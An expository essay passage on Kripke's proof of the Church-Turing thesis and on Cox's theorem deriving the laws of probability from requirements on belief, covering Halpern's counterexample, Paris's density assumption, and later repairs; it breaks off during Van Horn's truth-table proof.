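The philosopher Saul Kripke thought that logicians relied too heavily on Turing's argument I. Kripke (2000), in *From the Church-Turing Thesis to the First-Order Algorithm Theorem*, finds it hard to see how the claim that Turing proved a theorem about human calculation could meet modern standards of rigour. His alternative, which he set out at length in 2013, develops Turing's argument II. In that argument, Turing described a machine that finds every provable formula of first-order logic. Kripke's version runs as follows:

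1. A calculation is a deduction, because its result follows logically from the instructions and the input.
2. People can express the steps of any mathematical argument in a first-order language. Kripke calls this Hilbert's thesis.
3. By Gödel's completeness theorem, if a conclusion in a first-order language follows logically from certain premises, there is a formal proof of it from those premises.
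4. Turing's machine can search through all the formal proofs until it finds one that gives the result.

For example, suppose the instructions are to put 2 in a storage location and then add 3 to its contents. It follows logically that the location ends up containing 5. To find the value of a function f at 7, the machine would go through the proofs from the instructions for f until it reached one that ended with an equation for f(7).

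Gödel proved the completeness theorem, and Turing showed how to construct the machine, but Hilbert's thesis is a substantial assumption that nobody has proved. Hilbert himself thought mathematics needed second-order logic, which can also generalise about properties. The completeness theorem fails for second-order logic on its standard interpretation. If some calculations could be expressed only in that language, Kripke's argument would not cover them.

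The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that calculation is not special in being a deduction, since logic can also describe the effect of instructions that no computer could carry out. One example is "write 1 if the nth machine ever stops, and 0 if it doesn't". But this instruction and the number n do not always logically imply which digit to write, because one also needs to know whether the machine stops. Kripke's argument applies only where the instructions and the input alone imply the result, which is reasonable to require of a method that needs no ingenuity.

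### What a proof from axioms leaves open

All these derivations show that the Church-Turing thesis is true if certain premises about calculation are true. They leave open whether the premises are true of the informal concept. One could try to derive the premises from deeper axioms, but would then have to ask whether those axioms describe calculation correctly. Some of Turing's reasons are also facts about human beings rather than mathematics. Copeland and Shagrir quote his remark that "the human memory is necessarily limited", which is true but can't be proved mathematically.

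Moving the question in this way is still progress, because we can judge whether a clerk takes in only a limited number of symbols at a glance, whereas we can't check every effective method. Axioms also make disagreement more precise. As Dershowitz and Gurevich point out, anyone who believes there is an effective method for computing a non-recursive function has to reject at least one of their postulates. Kreisel worried that all the definitions might share a systematic error, which was hard to investigate when critics had only a list of equivalent formalisms to examine. A critic can now ask which of Turing's restrictions a person calculating by rule could break.

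Kleene thought that a proof of the thesis was impossible in principle, because the original notion of effective calculability is a "somewhat vague intuitive one". Mendelson answered in 1990 that mathematicians already accept a proof connecting the informal notion with an exact one. Textbooks treat it as obvious that people can effectively calculate every recursive function, and Mendelson called the simple argument for this "as clear a proof as I have seen in mathematics". The philosopher Janet Folina, however, holds that an argument involving an informal notion should not count as a proof.

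Mendelson is right that vagueness alone does not rule out a proof. "Bald" is vague, but a man with no hair is certainly bald and a man with a million hairs is certainly not. But his example does not show that the hard direction of the thesis is provable. The easy direction only requires recognising that following a machine's table takes no ingenuity, whereas the hard direction requires a premise that holds for every effective method, including any that people would hesitate to call effective.

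Turing did not think that he had proved his thesis. He wrote that all arguments for it were bound to be "fundamentally, appeals to intuition", and therefore "rather unsatisfactory mathematically". In 1954 he discussed the similar claim that every systematic method corresponds to a puzzle in which one makes substitutions by fixed rules. He called this claim "something between a theorem and a definition" and said that propaganda suited it better than proof. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that, for the Church-Turing thesis, the theorem might be that the thesis follows from Turing's account of the clerk, and the definition might be Church's proposal to identify effective calculability with recursiveness.

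In a manuscript not published until 2004, Turing compared the phrase "systematic method" to the word "vegetable". People understand "vegetable" well enough until someone asks about rhubarb or tomatoes. Likewise, an ordinary grasp of "systematic method" is enough to recognise a method when one sees it, but not to prove that no method can solve a problem, as in the negative answer to Hilbert's decision problem.

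## How does Cox's theorem derive probability from requirements on belief?

Cox's derivation, published in *Probability, Frequency, and Reasonable Expectation* (1946), starts from what reasonable people expect of degrees of belief, whereas Turing's starts from the limits of a clerk with pencil and paper. Jaynes (1995), in *Probability Theory*, retells Cox's derivation as the design of an imaginary robot that has to reason from incomplete information. This helps readers focus on how one ought to reason, since nobody expects a robot to share human lapses.

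### The requirements

Jaynes calls the robot's degrees of belief "plausibilities" and avoids the word "probability" until he has proved the laws. Every plausibility is relative to some background information, which can go unmentioned as long as it stays the same. The main requirements are these:

1. Plausibilities are real numbers, and a more plausible proposition has a larger number.
2. The plausibility of "not A" depends only on the plausibility of A. In other words, there is a function S such that if A has plausibility x, "not A" has plausibility S(x).
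3. The plausibility of "A and B" depends only on the plausibility of A and the plausibility of B given A. If these are x and y, "A and B" has plausibility F(x, y).
4. If there are several ways to work out a plausibility, they all give the same result. In particular, logically equivalent propositions are equally plausible.

The functions S and F are the same for every subject, whether the propositions concern dice or the word of a witness.

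Jaynes gives a practical reason for the first requirement, which is that a robot has to store each plausibility as some physical quantity, such as a voltage. Cox supports the second by pointing out that any argument that makes a conclusion more probable makes its negation less probable.

The third requirement is less obvious. Jaynes uses an example to show that the plausibility of "A and B" can't depend only on the separate plausibilities of A and B. It is quite plausible that a stranger has a blue left eye, that they have black hair, and that they have both. It is also quite plausible that a stranger has a brown right eye, but hardly plausible that they have a blue left eye and a brown right eye. The separate plausibilities can be the same in both cases, so they don't determine how plausible the combination is. The cases differ in how plausible the second feature is *given* the first. The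 engineer Myron Tribus examined all eleven combinations of two or more plausibilities on which the plausibility of "A and B" might depend. Only two passed his tests against extreme cases: the plausibility of A with that of B given A, and the plausibility of B with that of A given B. These amount to one option, since "A and B" means the same as "B and A".

Common sense also restricts the shape of the functions. If A becomes more plausible, "not A" should become less plausible, so S is a decreasing function. If either input to F increases, "A and B" should become more plausible, unless the other input represents impossibility. A tiny change in the inputs should never make the output jump, so both functions are continuous. Cox also assumed that they can be differentiated twice.

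### Two ways to group three propositions

Cox's example of Sir John Maundeville and Noah's Ark involves three propositions. Let A be that Sir John was recalling and not inventing, B that his memory was sound, and C that he had really seen the Ark. Let x be the plausibility of A, y that of B given A, and z that of C given both A and B. There are two ways to work out the plausibility of all three together:

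- Combine A and B first. "A and B" has plausibility F(x, y), and bringing in C gives F(F(x, y), z).
- Combine B and C first. Given A, "B and C" has plausibility F(y, z), and bringing in A gives F(x, F(y, z)).

Both results belong to the same proposition, so they must be equal:

F(F(x, y), z) = F(x, F(y, z)).

A function with this property is associative. Cox needed the equation to hold for all numbers x, y and z in the range of plausibilities, but the argument covers only the plausibilities of actual propositions, which turned out to be a serious gap.

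The associativity equation is a functional equation, which means that its unknown is a function rather than a number. The function F must satisfy the equation for every choice of x, y and z, and most functions don't. Suppose F averages its inputs, and let x = 0.8, y = 0.4 and z = 0.2. Averaging x and y gives 0.6, and averaging that with z gives 0.4. Averaging y and z first gives 0.3, and averaging x with that gives 0.55. A robot that used averages would therefore assign two different plausibilities to Sir John's story, depending on which pair it combined first.

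### Multiplication in disguise

Multiplication solves the equation, because (xy)z = x(yz). Other solutions look quite different, such as

F(x, y) = xy / (x + y − xy).

Under this rule, 1/2 combined with 1/2 gives 1/3. Combining that with another 1/2 gives 1/4, then 1/5, and so on. If we keep the label 1/2 but relabel 1/3 as 1/4, 1/4 as 1/8, 1/5 as 1/16, and so on, the rule becomes ordinary multiplication. For example, the original rule combines 1/3 and 1/4 into 1/6. The new labels of 1/3 and 1/4 are 1/4 and 1/8, and their product, 1/32, is the new label of 1/6.

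The same trick works for every F that meets the requirements:

1. Label certainty 1. Combining a plausibility with certainty leaves it unchanged, just as multiplying by 1 does.
2. Choose any plausibility a between impossibility and certainty, and label it 1/2. Label the result of combining a with itself 1/4, the result of combining three copies 1/8, and so on.
3. Find a plausibility b that gives a when combined with itself. There must be one, because F is continuous: certainty combined with itself gives more than a, and a combined with itself gives less. Label b √(1/2), or about 0.71. Then find a plausibility that gives b when combined with itself, label it about 0.84, and continue.
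4. Combining three copies of b with five copies of b gives eight copies. Associativity guarantees that the grouping makes no difference, so the labels multiply.
5. These labels come as close as one likes to every number between 0 and 1. Since F is continuous and increasing, every remaining plausibility has to take the label that fits between its neighbours.

If w(x) is the new label of x, then w(F(x, y)) = w(x) × w(y). The equation has so few solutions because it determines all the other labels once a is labeled.

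F must be strictly increasing. Taking the smaller of two numbers is also associative and continuous, but it is not strictly increasing, since the smaller of 0.3 and 0.5 is the same as the smaller of 0.3 and 0.9. Under this rule, combining any number with itself leaves it unchanged, but under multiplication this is true only of 0 and 1, so no relabelling can turn one rule into the other. The branch of mathematics that studies such operations is called topological semigroups. Dupré and Tipler, in *The Cox Theorem Unknowns and Plausible Value*, point out that its specialists had long known that there are infinitely many kinds of continuous associative operation on an interval of numbers, but essentially only one if the operation must be strictly increasing.

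Cox derived the result using calculus. Let F₁ and F₂ be the rates at which F changes with its first and second inputs, and let G = F₂/F₁.

1. Differentiate the associativity equation with respect to x and with respect to y, and divide the second result by the first. This gives G(x, F(y, z)) × F₁(y, z) = G(x, y).
2. The right-hand side doesn't contain z, so the left-hand side cannot vary with z. A further differentiation shows that G(x, y) × G(y, z) does not vary with y.
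3. For y to cancel out of that product, G(x, y) must have the form r × H(x) / H(y), where r is a constant and H is some function of one variable.
4. Substituting this and integrating gives w(F(y, z)) = w(y) × w(z)ʳ, where the logarithm of w is the integral of 1/H.
5. Putting this back into the associativity equation shows that r is 1.

Niels Henrik Abel worked on the equation in 1826. János Aczél solved it in 1966 without assuming that F has derivatives.

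Either route leads to the product rule:

w(A and B) = w(A) × w(B given A).

### From the product rule to the sum rule

It remains to find S, the function that takes w(A) to w(not A) on the new scale. Since "not not A" is the same proposition as A, applying S twice must return the original number. This requirement does not determine S, because both 1 − x and (1 − x)/(1 + x) satisfy it. The second function, for example, turns 1/2 into 1/3 and 1/3 back into 1/2.

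The product rule eliminates the second of these functions. Suppose that w(A) is 1/2, w(B) is 4/5, and at least one of A and B must be true. One can work out w(A and B) starting from A:

1. By the rule for "not", w(not B) = (1 − 4/5)/(1 + 4/5) = 1/9.
2. If B is false, A must be true, so "A and not B" is equivalent to "not B" and also has the value 1/9.
3. By the product rule, w(not B given A) is 1/9 divided by 1/2, or 2/9.
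4. By the rule for "not" again, w(B given A) is 7/11.
5. By the product rule, w(A and B) is 1/2 × 7/11, or about 0.318.

Starting from B, the same steps give 4/5 × 7/17, or about 0.329. A robot with this rule for "not" would contradict itself. If the rule is 1 − x instead, both calculations give 0.3.

In general, if w(A) is x and w(B) is y, the two calculations agree only if

x × S(S(y)/x) = y × S(S(x)/y).

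This is another functional equation. Cox differentiated it and rearranged the results until one side contained only a quantity u and the other side contained the same expression in a different quantity v. Since u can change while v stays fixed, both sides must equal a constant. That leaves a differential equation whose only suitable solutions are

S(x) = (1 − xᵐ)^(1/m), for some positive number m.

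In other words, w(A)ᵐ + w(not A)ᵐ = 1. The exponent m is harmless. Raising every value of w to the power m leaves the product rule as it was, because (ab)ᵐ = aᵐbᵐ. Writing p for wᵐ gives both rules in their usual form:

- **Product rule:** p(A and B) = p(A) × p(B given A).
- **Sum rule:** p(A) + p(not A) = 1.

The exponent depends on our arbitrary choice of 1/2 as the label for a. If we had given a the label 1/4 instead, every other label would have been squared too, and multiplication would still have worked. The sum rule picks out one of these scales as the most convenient.

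The rule for "or" follows, because "A or B" is false exactly when both A and B are false:

1. p(A or B) = 1 − p(not A and not B), by the sum rule.
2. This equals 1 − p(not A) × p(not B given not A), by the product rule.
3. Since p(not B given not A) is 1 − p(B given not A), the expression becomes p(A) + p(not A and B).
4. Since p(not A and B) is p(B) − p(A and B), the result is p(A) + p(B) − p(A and B).

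If A and B cannot both be true, the last term is 0 and their probabilities add. This is the third law of probability, which textbooks usually adopt as an axiom. The other two laws hold because p ranges from 0 for impossibility to 1 for certainty.

No further rules are necessary, since "and" and "not" are enough to express every proposition that can be built from others in true-false logic. In Jaynes's example, four propositions have 16 possible combinations of true and false. Once each combination has a probability, the rules determine the probability of all 65,536 propositions that one can build from the four.

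### One belief on several scales

Cox concluded that plausibilities are isomorphic to a probability, but they need not be probabilities themselves. Suppose a woman records her plausibilities as the squares of probabilities. A proposition with probability 0.6 then has plausibility 0.36, and its negation has plausibility 0.16. These add up to 0.52 instead of 1, so her numbers break the sum rule, but they still meet all of Cox's requirements. The plausibility of "not A" still depends only on that of A, since it can be found by taking the square root of 0.36, subtracting it from 1 and squaring the result. The plausibility of "A and B" is still the plausibility of A multiplied by that of B given A. Taking the square root of every number recovers the probabilities.

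*On Consistent and Calibrated Inference about the Parameters of Sampling Distributions* (Podobnik and Živko, 2005) derives the rules for other powers and for a logarithmic scale, on which certainty is 0. The table shows the same beliefs on three scales.

| | Probability | Square of probability | Natural logarithm of probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.36 | −0.51 |
| not A | 0.4 | 0.16 | −0.92 |
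| B given A | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.69 |
| A and B | 0.3 | 0.09 | −1.20 |
| To find "A and B" | multiply | multiply | add |

The logarithmic scale makes "and" simpler, but it makes "not" more complicated and assigns no finite number to an impossible proposition. Jaynes compares the choice of probabilities to physicists' choice of the Kelvin scale. Other temperature scales would also be correct, but the laws take their simplest form on the Kelvin scale.

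Cox's requirements don't fix the scale on which plausibility is measured, so some beliefs that break the laws of probability don't violate them. Suppose a man is 70 per cent confident of rain and 60 per cent confident of no rain. These two numbers alone don't violate the requirements, because he might be using an unusual scale. Raising both numbers to a power of about 1.6 gives 0.56 and 0.44, which add up to 1. But suppose he is also 50 per cent confident that a coin will land heads and 50 per cent confident that it won't. He finds heads less plausible than no rain, so he ought to find "not heads" more plausible than rain. Yet he gives 50 per cent to "not heads" and 70 per cent to rain. No change of scale can repair this, because a change of scale never alters which of two propositions is more plausible. The theorem can therefore be used to criticize how a person's beliefs fit together, but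 not a single pair of numbers unless the person has said what scale they are on.

### Rules without starting points

Cox's theorem determines how credences must relate to each other, but it supplies no initial credences except for certainty and impossibility. Podobnik and Živko point out that the product and sum rules are only relations between probabilities.

Cox thought most probabilities have no exact value, just as a trail of smoke has no exact length however carefully one measures it. The rules are still useful in such cases because they can set bounds. In one of his examples, someone says that at least three other candidates are more likely than a certain politician to win a nomination, and that the politician would have no better than an even chance in the election if nominated. The first claim puts his chance of nomination below 1/4, so by the product rule his chance of winning the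 election is below 1/8.

Cox showed that we can't fill the gap by giving probability 1/2 to every proposition about which we know nothing. If any two such propositions A and B both had probability 1/2, the product rule would make p(A and B) equal to half of p(B given A) and also to half of p(A given B), so those two conditional probabilities would always be equal. But they differ when A is "this animal is a poodle" and B is "this animal is a dog", because every poodle is a dog and most dogs are not poodles.

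Jaynes obtained some starting probabilities by also requiring the robot to assign the same plausibilities whenever it has the same knowledge. Suppose the robot knows that exactly one of n propositions is true and has no more reason to believe one than another. Swapping their names leaves its knowledge unchanged, so they must all be equally plausible, and each must have probability 1/n. If an urn holds ten balls that differ only in colour and three of them are black, the probability of drawing a black one is 3/10. The same reasoning covers dice and cards. Jaynes regarded how to translate most real evidence, such as the testimony of a witness, into numbers as an open research problem.

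### Probability as an extension of logic

Jaynes took the theorem to show that the laws of probability are principles of logic, whose use does not depend on chance or repeated trials. If every proposition has probability 0 or 1, the two rules reproduce true-false logic. Negation changes p to 1 − p, which swaps 0 and 1, and p(A) × p(B given A) is 1 only if A and B are both true. The rules also reproduce deduction. If A implies B, then "A and B" is equivalent to A, so p(B given A) is p(A) divided by p(A), which is 1.

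The rules also cover inferences that deductive logic doesn't license. Suppose that rain always makes the street wet, and the street is wet. It does not follow that it has rained, but rain has become more plausible. The product rule works in either order, so p(A) × p(B given A) = p(B) × p(A given B). Dividing by p(B) gives Bayes's rule:

p(A given B) = p(A) × p(B given A) / p(B).

*From Hume to Jaynes* (2025) presents this short derivation as proof that Bayes's rule is a requirement of consistency, not an empirical law. Suppose rain has probability 0.3, a wet street has probability 0.4, and rain always wets the street. The probability of rain given a wet street is then 0.3 × 1 / 0.4, or 0.75. If frequent street cleaning raises the probability of a wet street to 0.9, the result falls to 1/3. So the rule also determines how much the evidence supports a hypothesis, and surprising evidence supports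 it more. For Jaynes's robot, it is also a rule for learning, because "A given B" stands for the plausibility the robot assigns to A once it knows B.

Jaynes calls the rules "unique" because, by the theorem, any other set of rules for numerical plausibilities either amounts to the same rules on a different scale or violates one of the requirements. This is still a common way to introduce probability. *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026) calls probability "the unique and only consistent extension of logic to partial truths", up to a constant exponent, which is Cox's m.

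But the extension is unique only given requirements that go beyond true-false logic. True-false logic doesn't require numbers between true and false, or a single function S for every proposition. The analogy is also imperfect because the plausibilities of A and B don't settle how plausible "A and B" is, as the example of the eyes showed, whereas their truth values do settle whether it is true. *Relative plausibility versus probabilism* (2026), on legal proof, therefore overstates what the theorem shows when it argues that probabilities follow necessarily once jurors' comparisons of rival accounts meet "minimal coherence requirements". Jurors could avoid contradicting themselves without having a number for each account, and the theorem would then not apply to them.

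The result also depends on which logic is extended. *Natural information measures in Cox' approach for contextual probabilistic theories* (Holik, Plastino and Sáenz, 2018) describes a derivation that applies Cox's method to the propositions of quantum mechanics. For these propositions, "A and (B or C)" is not always equivalent to "(A and B) or (A and C)", and the method leads to the rules for quantum probabilities.

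Changing the requirements can have a similar effect. In *Reconstruction of finite Quasi-Probability and Probability from Principles*, Surace (2026) keeps ordinary logic but starts from values that may be complex numbers. Surace requires these values to stay coherent when the set of statements is enlarged or reduced. On a suitable scale, the values of mutually exclusive statements still add. But they include quasi-probabilities, which can be negative, so Surace needs a further condition to single out ordinary probabilities.

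## Where does Cox's proof have gaps, and what closes them?

Cox's derivation relies mainly on two requirements, that a function S exists for "not" and that a function F exists for "and". These requirements alone do not guarantee that plausibilities are rescaled probabilities.

### A detective with three grades of belief

Suppose a detective knows that exactly one of Ann, Ben and Cara stole a painting. She gives plausibility 1 to whatever her evidence proves, 0 to whatever it rules out, and 1/2 to everything else. Her plausibilities meet both requirements.

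For "not", S(x) is 1 − x. She gives 1/2 to "Ann did it" and 1/2 to "Ann didn't do it".

For "and", F(x, y) is the smaller of x and y. For example, she gives 1/2 to "Ann or Ben did it". If she learned that this was true, she would still give 1/2 to "Ann did it". Both numbers are 1/2, so F also gives 1/2, which is the plausibility she gives to "Ann did it" now.

No change of scale turns her plausibilities into probabilities. "Ann did it" and its negation are equally plausible, so each would need probability 1/2. The same goes for Ben and Cara, so the three suspects' probabilities would add up to 3/2.

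Didier Dubois and Henri Prade published a counterexample with the same F and S in 1990. It doesn't affect Cox's own version, because Cox required F to be twice differentiable and their F, the minimum function, has a sharp bend where its inputs are equal. Other versions exclude it by requiring F to be strictly increasing, a condition Van Horn calls essential in *Constructing a logic of plausible inference* (2003).

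*The Geometry of Knowing* (2026) requires only that F never decrease, so that one set of axioms can cover two theories. Choosing the minimum for F is supposed to give possibility theory. Choosing multiplication, and adding an axiom about exclusive propositions, gives probability. But the axioms also include a function like S, and possibility theory has no such function, because when A has possibility 1, "not A" can have any possibility from 0 to 1.

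### Halpern's twelve possibilities

Cox's proof still has a gap even if F is smooth and strictly increasing. In *A Counterexample to Theorems of Cox and Fine*, Halpern (1999) constructs a measure of belief over twelve possibilities, exactly one of which is true. They are divided into four groups of three, and each possibility has a weight. With one small exception, the plausibility of an event is its share of the total weight of the possibilities that the evidence leaves open.

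| Group | Weights | First, given the first two | First two, given all three | First, given all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 2, 6 | 3/5 | 5/11 | 3/11 |
| 2 | 5, 6, 8 (each × 10⁴) | 5/11 | 11/19 | 5/19 |
| 3 | 3, 8, 8 (each × 10⁸) | 3/11 | 11/19 | 3/19 |
| 4 | 3, 2, 14 (each × 10¹⁸) | 3/5 | 5/19 | (3 − δ)/19 |

The exception is in group 4. If the evidence leaves all three members of the group open, Halpern changes the first two weights from 3 and 2 to 3 − δ and 2 + δ, where δ is a tiny positive number. Their sum is still 5, so the first two members together keep the plausibility 5/19. If the evidence rules out any member, the weights stay at 3 and 2, so the first member still has plausibility 3/5 given the first two.

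In each row, F must combine the third and fourth columns into the last one. This gives two results for the numbers 3/5, 5/11 and 11/19:

1. By group 1, F(3/5, 5/11) = 3/11. By group 3, F(3/11, 11/19) = 3/19. So combining the first two numbers first gives 3/19.
2. By group 2, F(5/11, 11/19) = 5/19. By group 4, F(3/5, 5/19) = (3 − δ)/19. So combining the last two numbers first gives slightly less than 3/19.

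F is therefore not associative. Cox's argument about grouping three propositions doesn't prevent this, because it shows only that two calculations must agree if they give the plausibility of the same proposition, and here they end in different groups. The argument would apply only if there were a chain of four events, each contained in the one before, where the plausibility of the second given the first is 11/19, the third given the second is 5/11, and the fourth given the third is 3/5. Group 1 has 3/5 and 5/11, and group 2 has 5/11 and 11/19, but no chain has all three.

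Changing the scale can't turn this measure into a probability measure. Suppose g(x) were the probability corresponding to plausibility x. By the product rule, g(3/5) × g(5/11) × g(11/19) would equal g(3/19) by the first calculation and g((3 − δ)/19) by the second. Then g would assign the same probability to two different plausibilities, but a change of scale must be one-to-one.

F can still be very well behaved, because twelve possibilities produce only finitely many plausibilities, and so the requirement for "and" fixes F at only finitely many points. Halpern shows that a surface very close to ordinary multiplication can pass through all of them. This surface is infinitely differentiable, strictly increasing for inputs above 0, and symmetric in its inputs. S(x) is 1 − x, and the plausibilities of mutually exclusive events add. The example refutes several published versions of the theorem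 whose assumptions were weaker than these properties.

For any fixed body of evidence, the measure satisfies the three laws of probability. It violates only the rule that connects different bodies of evidence. Given group 4, the first member has plausibility (3 − δ)/19 and the first two together have 5/19. Under the rule, the plausibility of the first member given the first two should be the ratio of these, (3 − δ)/5, but it is 3/5.

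We can make the violation as small as we like by choosing a small enough δ. Halpern conjectures that all measures that meet Cox's assumptions are close, in some sense, to rescaled probabilities. If so, the gap may have little practical importance, but the theorem is supposed to establish an exact match.

The problem also arises when people only compare probabilities, without assigning numbers. Terrence Fine claimed in a 1973 theorem that comparisons such as "A given B is at least as probable as C given D", if they meet certain conditions, always agree with some numerical measure that has an associative F. The plausibility ranking in Halpern's example with twelve possibilities meets those conditions, but no such measure agrees with it.

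### Paris's theorem and the density assumption

The mathematician Jeff Paris had noticed the difficulty before Halpern and published a rigorous proof in 1994. Halpern lists five conditions that Paris adds to the two requirements on S and F:

1. Plausibilities are numbers from 0 to 1.
2. On any evidence that is not itself impossible, an impossible event has plausibility 0 and the evidence has plausibility 1.
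3. S is decreasing.
4. F is continuous, and strictly increasing in each input when both are above 0.
5. For any three numbers between 0 and 1, and any margin of error above zero, there is a chain of four events, each contained in the one before. The plausibilities of the fourth given the third, the third given the second and the second given the first are within that margin of the three numbers.

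Paris proved that any measure that meets all of these conditions is isomorphic to a probability. The fifth condition (Halpern's Par5) is the density assumption, which closes the gap shown by the example with twelve possibilities. It requires chains with plausibilities as close as we like to 3/5, 5/11 and 11/19. The two ways of grouping give equal results on each of these chains, so because F is continuous, they must also give equal results for 3/5, 5/11 and 11/19 themselves.

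No finite domain can meet this condition, because it has only finitely many plausibilities, and some numbers between 0 and 1 are not close to any of them. For a single toss of a fair coin, the only plausibilities are 0, 1/2 and 1. With twelve possibilities, there are at most 531,440. Each possibility can be outside the evidence, inside the evidence but outside the event, or inside both, which gives 3¹² = 531,441 combinations, and one of these is excluded because it leaves the evidence empty. Adding finitely many possibilities makes the gaps smaller but does not remove them.

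Paris admitted that this condition was not very appealing. Halpern doesn't find it natural, and points out that many domains of interest in AI are finite. The condition is especially awkward for Jaynes, who, as Terenin and Draper note, insisted on working with finite sets.

People still state the theorem without it. *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics*, for example, lists three assumptions: degrees of belief are real numbers, the system reduces to classical logic when everything is certain, and equivalent paths of inference give the same result. Halpern's measure meets all three, so they don't establish the conclusion. It meets the third because it never gives one proposition two different plausibilities on the same evidence.

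### Had Cox already assumed it?

Halpern presented the counterexample at a conference in 1996 and criticized Cox for overlooking the need for associativity to hold everywhere. Snow replied in *On the Correctness and Reasonableness of Cox's Theorem for Finite Domains* (1998) that Cox had made the assumption that rules out the counterexample. In a March 1999 message to an email list, Snow located the assumption on page 6 of Cox's 1946 article, just after the crucial equation.

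In May, Halpern conceded that Snow was "quite right" about this, but thought it made no difference to the results or their interpretation. In *Cox's Theorem Revisited*, Halpern adds that the assumption makes the theorem less compelling. If F is associative everywhere and has continuous second derivatives, then F is multiplication on some scale, whether or not it has anything to do with belief. Assuming associativity therefore comes close to assuming the product rule.

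Snow answered that the assumption had become unnecessary by 1978, when Cox explained the rules as relationships among variables and stated the range of values those variables could take. Halpern replied that Cox's views were irrelevant, and that anyone who relies on such an argument has to list its assumptions exactly.

Snow was right that Halpern's example is not a counterexample to what Cox proved in 1946. But Halpern is right about the argument for probabilism. Cox justified associativity by pointing out that a single proposition can't have two plausibilities. This gives a believer no reason to care whether F is associative for 3/5, 5/11 and 11/19 if she never has three beliefs that combine in that way.

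Besides associativity, Cox needed two equations for S to hold everywhere: S(S(x)) = x and a more complicated one. The sum rule depends on both. Again, the argument from consistency establishes them only for plausibilities that actual propositions have. Halpern shows that Paris's first four conditions are enough if the associativity of F and both equations for S hold for all numbers from 0 to 1. This version covers finite domains, but it assumes three equations about numbers that may not be anyone's degree of belief, and Halpern finds it hard to see the second equation for S as natural. We could avoid both equations for S by assuming that S(x) = 1 − x, as Cox did in 1978, but then we would be assuming much of the sum rule instead of proving it.

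Nir Friedman, a colleague of Halpern's, suggested requiring instead that no two conditional plausibilities in a single finite domain be equal, apart from certainties and impossibilities. Halpern didn't know whether this would be enough. Even if it is, the condition would exclude anyone who thinks the six faces of a die are equally likely.

### Adding coins and sharing a scale

We can add propositions that use the unused numbers, instead of making assumptions about those numbers. Halpern describes a version in which the believer also considers an unlimited series of fair coin tosses. Ten tosses, read as a binary number, can give any whole number from 0 to 1,023. The chance that the number is below 614 is about 0.5996. The chance that a second block of ten tosses gives a number below 465 is about 0.4541, and the chance that a third gives one below 593 is about 0.5791. Together, the three blocks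 provide a chain with values within 0.001 of 3/5, 5/11 and 11/19, and longer blocks come closer.

If someone can add the coins to her original domain and still meet all the requirements, her original plausibilities are isomorphic to a probability. Someone with the plausibilities in Halpern's twelve-possibility example can't do this. Once she considers enough coins, she has to break one of the requirements or revise one of her beliefs. It is at least odd for a set of beliefs to be reasonable only until the person who holds them considers coins. Still, this version requires her to have beliefs about events that don't interest her, and assumes that those beliefs will be consistent with her others.

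Another version uses infinitely many domains at once, such as dice, elections and the weather, and each domain can be finite. The functions F and S must be the same in every domain, so that a plausibility of 1/2 means the same strength of belief about an election as about a die. The chains that the density assumption requires can then come from different domains. Halpern considers this perhaps the most reasonable way to recover the theorem, and thinks it fits Jaynes's approach.

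Van Horn defends a similar assumption, called "universality", on the grounds that rules of logic are useful because they apply to every subject. Mathematicians would have made little progress if each new subject had needed its own rules. Van Horn also argues that one finite domain can have infinitely many plausibilities, because a proposition's plausibility varies with the background information. For example, the plausibility that a particular radioactive atom will decay within an hour is 1/2 if measurements show a half-life of one hour, and about 0.29 if they show a half-life of two hours. The measurements could show any half-life, so the plausibility could take infinitely many values.

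Halpern still objects that all these versions exclude belief with only finitely many grades. Van Horn replies that Halpern doesn't say why anyone would want that. One reason is that it is more realistic, since a person might only ever think of things as impossible, unlikely, even, likely or certain. But dropping the density assumption would not help her much, because her five grades would still conflict with a strictly increasing F. Suppose she finds each of four unrelated propositions likely. If F is strictly increasing, two of them together must be less than likely, three less plausible than two, and four less plausible than three. She then has to call all four together impossible, although they are not.

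### A proof without continuity

Dupré and Tipler object to assuming continuity at all, because propositions consist of finitely many symbols and so are more like whole numbers than like points on a line. Their proof avoids continuity and associativity by extending plausibility from propositions to unknown numbers. Each unknown number has a "plausible value" given the evidence, and the plausible value of a known number is the number itself. They treat a proposition as an unknown number that is 1 if the proposition is true and 0 if it is false. The plausible value of that number is the proposition's plausibility.

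For example, suppose a woman will receive the money in an envelope if B is true, and nothing otherwise. Assume that the amount in the envelope affects the plausible value of what she receives only through its own plausible value given B.

1. If she knows that the envelope contains r dollars, she will receive either r dollars or nothing. This is r times the unknown number for B.
2. Plausible values don't depend on the choice of units, so the plausible value of her payment is r times the plausibility of B.
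3. If she doesn't know the contents but their plausible value given B is r, the assumption implies that the answer is the same.
4. Now let the envelope contain one dollar if A is true and nothing if it is false. She receives a dollar exactly when A and B are both true, so the plausibility of "A and B" is the plausibility of A given B times the plausibility of B.

Dupré and Tipler point out that Halpern's F breaks the rule about units. If F obeyed it, multiplying the first input by r would multiply the output by r, so F(r, y) would equal r × F(1, y), which is r × y. This is the product rule, and the proof needs no density assumption.

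That one-line calculation also shows how much the rule assumes. The rule treats degrees of belief like amounts of money, which are multiplied by 100 when dollars are changed into cents, but it is less obvious that beliefs behave this way. Cox's original requirements leave the scale open, whereas Dupré and Tipler treat a plausibility as a point on a line segment, where distances already have a meaning. Someone who doubts that beliefs have numerical values will also doubt that every unknown quantity has a single plausible value.

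### Counting the rows of a truth table

The last group of repairs derives the missing plausibilities from symmetry. Clayton and Waddington's *Bridging the intuition gap in Cox's theorem* builds on Jaynes's principle that equivalent states of knowledge call for equal plausibilities, expressed as a rule that renaming propositions doesn't change their plausibilities. If one ball is drawn from an urn of n balls, the rule gives each ball the same plausibility, and urns of different sizes give a plausibility for every fraction. Clayton and Waddington can therefore prove the density condition and the strict increase of F instead of assuming them. Their proof uses eleven assumptions and no functional equations.

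*From Propositional Logic to Plausible Reasoning* (Van Horn, 2017) reduces the assumptions in Cox's proof to four, each of which preserves a feature of true-false logic. The premise is a statement of everything one knows.

1. Replacing the premise or the proposition with a logically equivalent one makes no difference to plausibility.
2. Defining a new symbol makes no difference to the plausibility of propositions that don't contain it.
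3. Adding a consistent premise about an unrelated subject makes no difference.
4. If the premise and A together imply B, but the premise and B together do not imply A, then A is less plausible than B.

Van Horn doesn't assume that plausibilities are numbers, that any two of them can be compared, or that functions such as S and F exist. The detective's three grades meet his first three requirements but not the fourth, because "Ann did it" implies "Ann or Ben did it" and the detective finds the two equally plausible.

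The proof counts rows of a truth table. For example, the premise "A or B" is true in three rows: A and B are both true, only A is true, or only B is true.

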